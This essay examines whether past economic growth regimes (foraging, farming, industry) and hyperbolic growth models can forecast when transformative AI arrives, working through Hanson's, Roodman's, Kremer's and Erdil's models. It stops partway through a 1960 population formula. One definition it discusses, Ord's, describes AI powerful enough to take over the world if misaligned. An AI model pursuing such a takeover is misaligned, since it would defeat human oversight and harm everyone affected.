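# Whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions are a guide to when transformative AI will arrive

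## Growth rates, growth regimes and transformative AI

The world economy grew many times faster after the agricultural revolution, which began about 10,000 years ago, and again after the industrial revolution, which began a little over 200 years ago. Some economists and forecasters reason that because growth has sped up at least twice, it may do so again, and AI seems to them the most plausible cause. Others doubt that anyone can predict a date from two events so far apart, or see the same history as one long acceleration with no real breaks. Both groups use a few ideas from growth economics and forecasting.

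### World product and doubling times

World product, also called gross world product (GWP), is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) prefers it to population as a measure for recent history because it reflects technology and capital as well as the number of people. David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates world product at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and about $74 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars to adjust for inflation.

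An economy that grows by 3% a year is 1.03^n times its original size after n years. It doubles when 1.03^n = 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln 1.03, or 0.693 ÷ 0.0296, which is about 23 years. For low growth rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives roughly the same answer. Three per cent is close to the world economy's current growth rate. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1% this year.

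Writers on the subject commonly divide the past into three growth regimes, long periods with a roughly stable typical growth rate. Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, gives their rough starting dates. The doubling times below are Hanson's, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Era | Began roughly | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
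| Foraging | millions of years ago | 224,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 909 years | 0.08% |
| Industry | 200 years ago | about 15 years | 4.7% |

The apparent precision of the first two doubling times comes from curve-fitting and is not very reliable. The third describes the economy as Hanson saw it in 2000. Growth has been slower since then. By Roodman's figures, world product took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

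### The Malthusian economy

For most of the past, scholars have estimates of population but hardly any of economic output. They infer output from population using a theory that the English economist Thomas Malthus published in 1798.

In a Malthusian economy the supply of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before, and wages fall as population rises. High wages lead to more births and fewer deaths, and low wages do the opposite. Suppose a village gets a better strain of wheat. Wages rise and more children survive, but the larger population pushes wages back down until births match deaths again, leaving the village with more people at the old wage.

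*From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era* gives the equations that most empirical work on the theory uses. Without their terms for random shocks, they are:

- wage: w = α − βp
- birth rate: b = c₁ + γw
- death rate: d = c₂ − δw

Here w is the logarithm of the real wage, p the logarithm of population, α the level of technology, and b and d the birth and death rates; the other letters are constants. Each year p changes by b − d, so population settles where births equal deaths, which happens when w = (c₂ − c₁) ÷ (γ + δ). Technology does not affect this wage, but it does affect the population at which the system settles, given by p = (α − w) ÷ β. If β is one half, for example, an invention that would raise wages by 10% at a given population eventually raises population by 21% and leaves wages unchanged.

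There is decent evidence that the pre-industrial world worked like this. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries with different land productivity and levels of technology. Better land and better technology went with significantly denser populations but had no significant effect on the standard of living. This result is what the theory predicts, though it cannot establish that the effect was exactly zero.

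Population can therefore stand in for output. Roodman's figure for output in 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's number for bare subsistence. A graph of ancient economic growth is thus almost a graph of ancient population growth, and it can be no more accurate than the population estimates it is based on.

The shortcut stops working around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose, according to Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), another Open Philanthropy study. By Roodman's account, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968. It has since halved, while growth in total output has slowed much less.

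### Three curves through one history

Exponential growth, which keeps the same percentage rate, is a straight line on a logarithmic graph of world product over time. A straight line from Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE to his figure for 2019 implies a doubling about every 775 years, which is far too slow for the present and probably too fast for the earliest millennia. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* calls a constant rate a poor model, since actual rates have ranged over five orders of magnitude. A straight line fits shorter periods very well. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, as Davidson notes, and most long-range economic forecasts extend that trend.

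A second curve is made of several straight lines instead of one, each steeper than the last. If the graph shows the growth rate instead of the level, history looks like a staircase, with long flat periods separated by short, steep increases. Hanson, who has fitted a model of this kind to the data, described the pattern in a 2016 Fox Business interview, *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests About the Next*. He said that growth was steady within each age, and that within a single doubling time of the old economy, the new one was doubling 50 or more times faster.

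Hyperbolic growth has no treads. The percentage rate rises with the size of the economy, according to the formula

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is world product, s is a constant, and B sets how strongly size speeds up growth. With B at zero, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. With B at 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 1,000 years, then 500, then 250. However many of these intervals one adds together, the total never exceeds 2,000 years. The formula therefore passes every finite size before a definite date, and at that date it gives infinity.

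In the discussion of Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman pointed out that any B above zero leads to infinity in finite time. The hyperbolic view therefore doesn't require B = 1, though people sometimes equate the two. Using data since 10,000 BCE, he estimates B at about 0.55, which means each doubling takes roughly 68% as long as the last. No economy can be infinite, and he reads the projection as a sign of direction, or of instability, more than as a literal forecast.

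It is hard to tell by eye whether world output has grown in steps or along a hyperbola. *Hyperbolic growth*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, lists the successive doublings of world output since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. These numbers could reflect a smooth acceleration, or two periods of steady growth with a long acceleration between them. After 1975, however, the doublings lengthen to 20 years and then to more than 20. This slowdown fits poorly with hyperbolic growth, and AI Impacts likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen well behind the accelerating trend.

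The choice of axes also affects how large the two revolutions look. Roodman draws one graph on which 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2047 are equally spaced, which turns the hyperbola into a straight line. The data lie close to that line, and the revolutions appear as small deviations from it. But 2047 is the year in which his fitted formula goes to infinity, so the hyperbola is already built into the axis. Hanson plots growth rates against the size of the economy, which requires no reference date, although the data look noisier.

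Garfinkel raised a fourth candidate in the same discussion. He thought that if growth was not hyperbolic, the most likely alternative was messier than Hanson's steps, a series of eras with no clean pattern, each with a rough limit on how fast growth could be.

### What counts as transformative AI

Transformative AI loosely means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Predicting when it will arrive requires a more precise threshold, and writers have chosen quite different ones.

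One economic definition of transformative AI, used by Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra, is AI that makes world output grow by around 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Davidson asks about explosive growth, which he defines as more than 30% a year. At 30%, an economy doubles in a little over two and a half years.

In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses a different kind of threshold. He defines transformative AI as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims other than those its makers intended. He chose this point because people will mostly want their plans to have produced results before then. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he called it the deadline for alignment, the work of giving AI systems the right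 aims.

The two thresholds are further apart than they may seem. In the standard growth models that Davidson reviews, output per person grows in the long run at the same rate as technology, currently about 2% a year in the leading economies. If AI doubled the pace of technology, that 2% would become 4%, and world growth would rise from about 3% to about 5%. World output would then double every 14 years instead of every 23, a large acceleration but still far short of Cotra's 20% growth. The takeover condition is even less closely tied to economic statistics because it concerns what a system could do, and a system might meet it in a year of normal world growth.

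Forecasts that use these definitions therefore predict different events. Ord's median date is 2038, with an 80% range that runs from 3 years to 100 years away. Cotra's draft report, as Davidson cites it, gave about even odds by 2050. Ord's date could reasonably be earlier even if he and Cotra agreed about everything except the definition. In Cold Takes' *Most Important Century*, Karnofsky uses the term in another sense, to mean systems that automate scientific and technological advance and so bring about a "qualitatively unfamiliar future". He gives no growth figure.

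Statisticians can check whether the economic definition has been met, but only after the event. Ord's definition is vaguer, and he defends the vagueness by comparing the situation to hikers who see a mountain rising through cloud. They can sensibly plan for the cloud from far below, even though nobody can say exactly where it begins once they are in the first haze. That seems right for planning, but the vagueness makes it harder to judge later whether a forecast came true.

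### Four questions that people run together

A claim that history points to an AI transition may address any of four questions: whether another shift to much faster growth will come, when, how abruptly, and whether AI would cause it. Evidence on one question is often little help in answering the others.

In a note in Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that if history is a series of distinct growth regimes, then a further, faster regime is a real possibility. He concedes that there is no very strong reason to expect the timing of these regimes to follow a pattern. Someone who accepts both points could be fairly confident that another shift will come but have almost no idea in which century.

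Timing and abruptness are also separate. A shift could begin 200 years from now and finish within five years, or it could have begun already and take several generations. History alone cannot show whether AI would cause the shift, because it contains no earlier case of AI. The argument that AI would speed up growth has to come from economic theory and from what AI systems can do. A new regime could also have some other source (Hanson mentions nanotechnology), and AI could meet Ord's takeover condition before growth changed at all. The next change could also be a slowdown. Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible because population growth is slowing, and growth in the number of researchers is probably slowing with it.

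### Base rates

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. A forecaster can use it as a starting probability before looking at the details of the current case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called a forecast based on such frequencies an outside view, and a forecast based on the details of the case an inside view. They found that people predict more accurately when they add the outside view to the inside view.

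Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applies the distinction between inside and outside views to world product. The inside view is that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, since population growth is slowing and poorer countries will run out of room to catch up. The outside view leaves out these details and is based on the very long-run history of growth rates, which have risen a great deal.

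When that history is used to estimate the chance of another acceleration in growth, the choice between counting in centuries and counting in doublings of world product can matter more than anything else. Roodman counts at least two marked accelerations in the last 10,000 years. Two in 100 centuries suggests a chance of about 2% for the next century. But world product doubled between 15 and 16 times from 10,000 BCE to 2019, so the same two accelerations also amount to about one in every eight doublings. A century of 3% growth contains more than four doublings, and if each carries the same chance of an acceleration, the probability of one within the century is above 40%.

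A base rate also depends on which past cases count as comparable. On the staircase view, these are the two jumps. The hyperbolic view has no jumps to count, so the estimate depends instead on how the growth rate has responded to the size of the economy over the whole series. Roodman has warned against making too much of the labels, since both models are arguably outside views.

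## The case that growth changes in abrupt, unpredictable shifts

Someone who sees economic history as a staircase can argue from it to a practical conclusion about AI. The argument has five steps:

1. World growth has changed mainly through rare jumps, with fairly steady growth in between.
2. Each jump was large, so that the economy afterwards grew many times faster than before.
3. Nothing in the earlier growth trend gave the date of the next jump.
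4. Another jump is possible, and AI could cause it.
5. It is therefore wiser to prepare for a jump than to try to predict its date.

The forecaster Ege Erdil argues for the first four steps in Metaculus' *Phase Transitions and AGI* (2022), an essay he entered in a contest on AI progress. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) He does not take the fifth step. He thinks the two past jumps hold enough information for a rough forecast, and he makes one. The fifth step also doesn't follow from his premises alone, because even if we can't date a jump from the growth trend, we might be able to date it from something else, such as the progress of AI itself.

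### Erdil's reading of the two jumps

Erdil rounds Hanson's doubling times for the growth regimes, which he calls phases, to 100,000 years for foraging, 1,000 for farming and 10 for industry, to within a factor of two. The transition from foraging to farming took about 1,000 years, one hundredth of the foraging doubling time. The transition from farming to industry took about 200 years, a fifth of the farming doubling time. Both were fast compared with the growth that came before them, but each took longer than a human lifetime.

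Erdil supports the third premise with the example of the year 1400. Industry was then growing no faster than anything else, so an observer would have had little reason to expect it to reshape the economy. Judging from the two past cases, he thinks the signs of a shift appear less than half the economy's doubling time in advance, which today would mean less than a decade. If so, today's ordinary-looking economy is weak evidence against a shift later this century.

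He argues that a third jump is possible because two have already happened. Davidson, writing for Open Philanthropy, reaches the same conclusion because growth has risen greatly over history, nobody is sure why, and 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out a further rise. If a shift comes within a century or so, Erdil puts the odds that AI causes it at 65%. He can't see how any other foreseeable technology would plausibly cause one. He goes no higher because the cause might be something nobody can yet foresee, just as nobody in 1400 could foresee industry.

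Crawford (2025), who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, makes a similar guess in *AI can dramatically expand human agency*. He thinks AI is the best candidate to start a fourth age after foraging, farming and industry, which would bring sustained double-digit growth if it continued their pattern. But he expects AI to take decades to transform most sectors, because people still have to adapt it to each new use at human speed.

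### From two jumps to a forecast

Erdil measures the length of a regime in doublings of world product instead of years. By Hanson's figures, foraging lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.5. The industrial regime has lasted about 10 so far. These numbers are much closer together than the lengths in years, so Erdil thinks they can support a forecast.

He assumes that every doubling carries the same chance of being the regime's last. He starts from a prior meant to be neutral about how large that chance is, then updates it on the two completed regimes and on the 10 industrial doublings that have passed without a jump. The result works out as

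P(more than n further doublings) = (26.4 ÷ (26.4 + n))²

where 26.4 is simply 8.9 + 7.5 + 10. The chance of a jump within two doublings is then about 14%, the figure he uses. To raise 14% to even odds, the world would have to be six times more likely to look as it does if a jump were that close than if it were not. In 2022 Erdil thought the evidence from AI came nowhere near that.

His headline median of about 7 more doublings, or 140 years at 20 years each, comes from a simpler calculation with a fixed 10% chance per doubling. The formula above gives a median of about 11. He also tried a Pareto distribution, which allows for occasional very long regimes and gives a median of about 175 from the same inputs. He reasonably sets that version aside because it gives a substantial probability to thousands of doublings, which an economy could not achieve without running into physical limits. Still,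 the forecast depends mostly on the assumptions, since three defensible treatments of two data points give such different medians.

Erdil's views have since changed. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review written with Tamay Besiroglu, he took the possibility of explosive growth seriously but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted, partly because the prediction extends growth models beyond the conditions in which they have been seen to work. In April 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AI that can do everything a remote worker does around 2045. The arrival of such AI is a different event from a regime shift, but 2045 is only about one doubling away. This suggests that he now gives more weight to evidence about AI than to the prior from history.

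### Hanson's data

Erdil takes the regimes, the size of the jumps and the number of doublings in his essay from Hanson's model, so the first two premises depend heavily on it. According to Roodman, Hanson was the first to model economic output, rather than population, over such a long span. The numbers differ between versions of Hanson's paper, and those below come from the version of 3 May 2000 unless another is named.

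Hanson fits his curves to 54 estimates of world product between 2 million BCE and 2000 CE, measured by the number of people the output could have kept alive at subsistence level. Most of the estimates are from the economist Brad DeLong, who derived ancient output from ancient population. The population figures back to 10,000 BCE come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes their method as "educated guess-work".

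For the period before 10,000 BCE, Hanson discarded DeLong's numbers and used two estimates from genetic research: about 10,000 people two million years ago, and half a million around 750,000 BCE. If there were about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, the population had doubled between eight and nine times in two million years, or about once every 230,000 years. The fitted foraging doubling time of 224,000 years is therefore based on little more than three guesses. It also changed more between versions than the farming and industrial doubling times. Finney (2000), in a mailing-list reply to Hanson, discussed a March 2000 version in which it was 130,000 years, while the other two were practically the same as in May.

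Erdil also mentions the possibility that the foraging regime began only around 200,000 BCE and doubled every 10,000 years. Growth under farming would then have been about 11 times faster than under foraging, compared with nearly 250 times using Hanson's figures. That is still a large jump, but the two jumps would no longer look similar.

The modern part of the series has a different problem, which is that price statistics poorly capture the value of new kinds of goods. About three-quarters of world spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. DeLong (1998) therefore multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by a further factor of four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary, and also published a series without this adjustment. Hanson used DeLong's preferred series, which includes it. The adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth over two centuries,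 which makes the industrial jump look larger.

### How the model makes a jump

Hanson's first model treats the world economy as the sum of several sectors, each growing exponentially at its own rate. A fast sector that starts very small makes no visible difference for a long time. Once it rivals the others in size, total growth rises to its rate. Christiano, who doubts that industry marked a real break, thinks farming may have worked like this. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he described the food supply as the food people find plus the food they make. The amount people find hardly grows, so the growth rate of the total changes when the amount they make becomes large.

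A good fit required four exponential terms, and using only three gave a visibly much worse fit. The four terms had doubling times of 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years and 15 years. The 58-year term matches no obvious era. Hanson thought it was needed only because the move from farming to industry was slower than a simple sum of exponentials allows.

He therefore replaced the sum with a formula that lets each transition be sharp or gradual. Economists call it a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form, after the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one activity can replace another in production:

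C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old regime, y is the output of the new one, and a is a constant that Hanson calls the power. When a = 1, the formula is x + y. As a becomes very large, the result approaches the larger of x and y, and growth switches instantly when y overtakes x. As a falls towards zero, the transition becomes infinitely slow.

The effect of a follows from the growth rate. If x grows at rate g and y at the faster rate h, the combined economy grows at

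(1 − w) × g + w × h, where w = y^a ÷ (x^a + y^a)

The weight w on the new rate is one half when x and y are equal. The ratio w ÷ (1 − w) is (y/x)^a, which grows at the rate a × (h − g). For w to rise from 10% to 90%, that ratio must go from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase, and since ln 81 is 4.39 this takes

4.39 ÷ (a × (h − g)) years.

So a transition is quick if a is high or if the new regime is much faster than the old one. The table gives the fitted values from the May 2000 version and the transition lengths calculated from them.

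| Regime | Doubling time, sum of four terms | Doubling time, CES | Power a of the transition into it | Years for w to rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | – | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 2.4 | about 2,400 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 0.094 | about 430 |

The industrial transition is shorter in years than the farming transition, but much more gradual relative to the doubling times of the economies before and after it. The farming transition took about 1% of a foraging doubling time, while the industrial transition takes nearly half a farming doubling time and almost 70 industrial doubling times. It is also still under way, and in the fitted model the new regime does not catch up with the old one until 2020.

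Hanson interprets a power above one as a sign that the new regime displaces the old, and a power below one as a sign that the two help each other. Farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming released workers for industry, and industrial techniques improved farming. This is plausible, but it is a problem for the first premise, because in the best-known model of growth as a series of jumps, the industrial revolution, the better documented of the two transitions, is a slow change lasting centuries.

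The date of 2020 also makes it hard to say what the new regime is, since factories and cities had overtaken farming long before then. Hanson looked for something that had grown at the new rate well before the whole economy did, and found that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product was doubling about once a century. He took this as weak evidence that the real change was in how knowledge spreads, from the slow diffusion of seeds and artefacts to networks of specialists who publish.

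### Why a faster regime might have to wait

Hanson's model adds exponentials together, which describes the growth curve but doesn't explain it. Roodman points out that in this model the growth behind every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors, at levels too small to measure. That can't be literally true, because an industrial sector that doubled every 15 years and took the lead in 1903 would have been nearly 800 doublings smaller in 10,000 BCE, far less than the output of one person. That sector must have started at some point, and the model doesn't explain why it started when it did.

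Hanson suggests that a new way of growing may not work at all until an economy reaches a minimum size, density or level of technology. A specialist journal, for instance, needs enough people in one field to write and read it. Below the threshold, the faster kind of growth does not exist even on a small scale, and the old growth rate continues with no sign of the coming change.

In a second version of the idea, people discover the new growth regime by chance, and they make more attempts in a larger economy. The jump is still loosely tied to the economy's size. In an economy growing at a steady rate, half of all attempts ever made fall within the latest doubling, so success is likely to come within a few doublings of when it first becomes reasonably probable. In a farming economy, though, a few doublings took two or three thousand years.

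Either version would explain why the earlier trend did not reveal the date of the shift. But someone who knew what the new regime required could watch for those conditions, so the date is not unknowable in principle. The third premise is therefore easier to defend if it covers only total output, rather than everything an observer might measure.

Garfinkel suggested possible thresholds in the discussion of his essay. Foragers who move from place to place cannot accumulate much capital. Farming economies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy, and on wind and animals for transport. He also recounts the economic historian Robert Allen's explanation of how England passed the second threshold. Expanding trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. After that, the proceeds from inventions could fund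 new ones.

Christiano objected that a long list of differences between farming and industrial societies makes a jump harder to explain, since all of them would have to change together. If they had changed at different times, growth would have risen smoothly. Garfinkel answered that one can believe they changed within the same few centuries without knowing why, and that some of the changes probably caused others. The evidence for a jump would then have to come from history rather than theory. Roodman has seen no simple set of equations that produces growth in episodes. He finds it plausible that growth accelerates that way, but he also gives significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes have already happened, which would make the fourth premise false without affecting the first.

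### The next doubling time

Hanson can predict a further regime only by assuming that it will resemble the earlier ones. He takes the factor by which growth sped up in each earlier shift and applies it to the current regime. Growth was about 250 times faster under farming than under foraging, and about 145 times faster under industry than under farming. He gets a third factor, about 150, by treating the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, as the regime before foraging. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks for the next regime.

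Hanson called this a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate, but the precision disappears under a different model. A sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8% by his measure, against 1.7% for the CES form), and the same reasoning then gives next doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. An economy that doubles every four years grows by 19% a year, which is below Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth.

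The forecast also changed as Hanson revised the paper. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) forecast a doubling time between one month and four years, with the shift coming within about 50 years. The abstract of the December 2000 version refers to a doubling time "measured in days, not years" and describes the historical evidence for it as weak. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* (2014) with these growth modes and the two-week figure, but adds that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously does not depend on such curve-fitting.

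The suddenness comes almost entirely from the assumed speed of the new regime, which would arrive abruptly even if the transition were of the gradual, industrial type. With a power of 0.094 and a new doubling time of 2.3 weeks, w rises from 10% to 90% in about three years. In Hanson's illustration, the economy grows more in the first six years after the change becomes noticeable than it had in the previous two million years.

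There would also be no obvious point at which the shifts stop. If each regime lasts about ten doublings, and each regime's doublings take a hundredth as long as those of the regime before, all the later regimes together last hardly any longer than the first of them. Roodman notes that a series of shifts continued in this way also reaches infinity in finite time, much as a hyperbola does. Hanson expects physical limits to intervene within a few decades at most.

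### Fitting eight numbers to 54 guesses

Each of Hanson's models has eight free parameters. The sum has a starting level and a growth rate for each of four terms, and the CES form has the same for three terms, plus two powers. A hyperbola has only three parameters. Hanson's best one fitted much worse, with an average error of 10%, and predicted an infinite economy in 2004. Some of the eight-parameter models' better fit is to be expected from their five extra parameters.

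Christiano put the objection in terms of probability. If three exponentials and a simpler curve seem equally likely in advance, the first hypothesis spreads its probability over many more combinations of settings, so any particular combination starts out less likely and needs more support from the data. Another participant in the discussion found this only mildly persuasive, because knowledge of how similar systems behave could easily outweigh the difference in complexity.

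Roodman raised a more basic objection, which is that Hanson did not state how the errors should behave, as a modeller must to say that one curve fits better than another. Modellers usually require each error to be independent of its neighbours. Hanson reports that his largest errors came from fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, which his model leaves out. Neighbouring estimates therefore tend to fall on the same side of the curve, so the 54 estimates carry much less information than 54 independent ones would.

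### The record since 2000

A fairer test of the model uses data from years that Hanson did not have. In the CES version, industrial growth has not yet reached its full speed, and the economy should be moving slowly towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12% a year. Hanson repeated this in 2004 in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, describing the economy as slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years.

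Growth since 2000 shows no sign of the rise that the fitted formula predicts. The formula gives world growth of 5.1% in 2000, 5.7% in 2020 and 5.9% in 2026, so world product should have multiplied by 2.7 between 2000 and 2019. By Roodman's figures it only doubled, which is 3.7% a year, and growth is now closer to 3%. DeLong's allowance for new goods explains part of the gap, but adding the same 0.7 points to growth since 2000 brings it only to about 4.4%, a full point too low. The sum of four exponentials, which Hanson liked less, fits better. It levels off at a 15-year doubling time, which implies that world product multiplied by about 2.4 over the same period.

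Erdil replies that the CES model gets the details wrong because industry reached different countries at different times. It began in Britain and the Netherlands, moved to the rest of Europe and its offshoots, and later came to Japan. A single curve for the whole world has to fit all these separate starts, and he thinks this is why the fit delays the industrial regime until 2020.

A sudden jump in one country's growth can look like a long, smooth acceleration in the world total. Suppose a country with 2% of world output switches overnight to 3% annual growth, while everyone else stays at 0.1%. World growth is 0.16% at first, but reaches 0.9% after a century and 1.8% after a century and a half, although no country's growth rate has changed since the first day. Garfinkel similarly sees no reason why the global curve should resemble the sum of two exponentials during such a messy process.

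A staggered spread explains a slow climb to the industrial rate, but it does not support a rate of 12%, because world growth in the example can never exceed 3%. Growth also rose slowly within Britain, and Erdil accepts that the industrial shift was gradual even apart from its uneven spread.

Hanson has since moved away from the fitted powers. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he treats the two transitions as about equally sudden. He describes growth as accelerating smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until 5,000 years ago, when the farming world was growing at nearly full speed, much as growth accelerated between 1600 and 1900. On those dates, each transition took between a third and a half of the old economy's doubling time. He expects the next one to take less than five years, a third of a 15-year doubling time, and to end with an economy that doubles every month or faster.

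Dropping the 12% rate also changes the forecast of a doubling time in weeks. World product now doubles about every 20 years, so the industrial economy grows roughly 45 times as fast as the farming economy did. Hanson's method then gives a next doubling time of about one month if the next jump is as large as the jump to farming, and about five months if it is as large as the jump to industry. Under his formula, with the power still at 0.094, the main part of the transition would last between 5 and 30 years instead of three.

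## The case that growth has accelerated continuously

Hanson's model, in which growth jumps from one steady rate to a faster one, needs a separate explanation for each jump. An older line of work explains the whole history of growth with one feedback loop, in which larger populations produce more ideas and those ideas allow populations to grow larger. On this view growth accelerates almost all the time, and the farming and industrial revolutions were periods when it ran slightly above a single accelerating trend.

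### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned the idea into a model with three links. The first runs from people to ideas. He assumes that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on how many other people there are. An invention costs the same to make whether a village or a continent uses it, and one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else. A population twice as large therefore improves technology twice as fast:

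growth rate of technology = r × p

where p is population and r is the rate of invention per person.

The second link runs from ideas to output. With a fixed amount of land, output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology and α is below one.

The third link, from output back to people, is the Malthusian one, which keeps income per person at subsistence. That income is A × p^(α−1), which stays constant only if p rises in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is two-thirds, population grows three times as fast as technology. Joining the links gives

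growth rate of population = r × p ÷ (1 − α)

This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1, and total output follows the same curve because output per person never changes.

Growth still accelerates even if ideas get harder to find. Kremer considers a version of his model, suggested by the economist Charles Jones, in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. Growth then rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, which still gives a hyperbola, though a gentler one.

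Kremer checked the prediction against 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual population growth, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. The slope was almost the same when he used only the data after 200 BCE. Population growth also began accelerating long before industry. It was less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% between the years 1 and 1600.

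Most of these numbers come from the same educated guesses that Hanson used, and Garfinkel doubts that they can support strong conclusions. Kremer defends them by arguing that McEvedy and Jones, who made the guesses, pictured population as rising after each great invention and then levelling off, so any bias should have made growth look more like a series of steps. But in one of his own tests, which left out the data after 1960, Kremer found a break in the relationship at 1800. This supports a step, and he thinks it plausible that people became more inventive around then.

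### Regions cut off by the sea

Many things besides population rose over the same millennia, so the world record alone cannot show that population was the cause. Kremer therefore compared regions that had developed separately since the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If all five started with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more inventors and their technology should have advanced faster.

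The table shows Kremer's figures for about 1500, when regular contact was resuming. The last column gives the densities his model predicts after he sets the rate of invention to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
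| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.007 | 0 | 0 | – |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and fire-making, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Four inhabited regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so Kremer puts the probability of this order arising by chance at 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

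This is better evidence than the world series because the regions had the same stretch of time but different numbers of people, though there are only four or five cases. Larger landmasses also have more species to domesticate and more climates to learn from, so land area could have mattered for reasons other than the number of inventors. The model also predicts the regions' ranking better than their actual densities. It predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas, and matching the Old World requires a rate of invention about six times higher than the one Kremer's world series implies.

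Erdil also objects that if larger populations produce more inventions, industry should have started in China or India, or at least in France or Spain, rather than in Britain and the Netherlands. Kremer argues that ideas cross borders, so a country can draw on inventors everywhere, and that institutions and income also affect how inventive people are. He expects such differences to average out over centuries and across the whole world. This defends the model as an account of total world growth, but the model still explains little about why growth took off in one place and decade and not another. Erdil also points out that industry then spread to China and India only with great difficulty.

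### The date at which the formula gives infinity

The date at which hyperbolic growth reaches infinity takes only a few lines to derive. If the growth rate is s × y^B, then output changes by

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

Moving everything with y to one side gives y^−(1+B) dy = s dt. Adding up the left side from today's output to infinity gives 1 ÷ (B × y^B), and the right side gives s × T, where T is the number of years until infinity. So

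T = 1 ÷ (B × s × y^B) = 1 ÷ (B × g)

because s × y^B is simply today's growth rate, g. Nothing else about the economy matters. At 3% growth, B = 0.5 gives 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years.

| B | Years to infinity from 3% growth | Years until growth passes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 333 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 60 |
| 1 | 33 | 30 |

The last column follows from the same formula, which makes the time remaining inversely proportional to the growth rate. Growth is ten times faster when a tenth of the time is left. The growth rate therefore rises without a jump, but most of the increase comes near the end. With B at 0.5, growth would take 33 years to go from 3% to 6%, and only 27 more to reach Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

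### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, had done a similar calculation for population in 1960. Their paper in *Science* gave the date of infinity in its title: Friday, 13 November 2026. They reasoned that animals in a crowded habitat compete with each other, whereas people can communicate and so can combine against nature, which makes a larger population more successful. They then fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. B came out at almost exactly 1, and the formula was

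population = 179 billion ÷ (years left)^0.99

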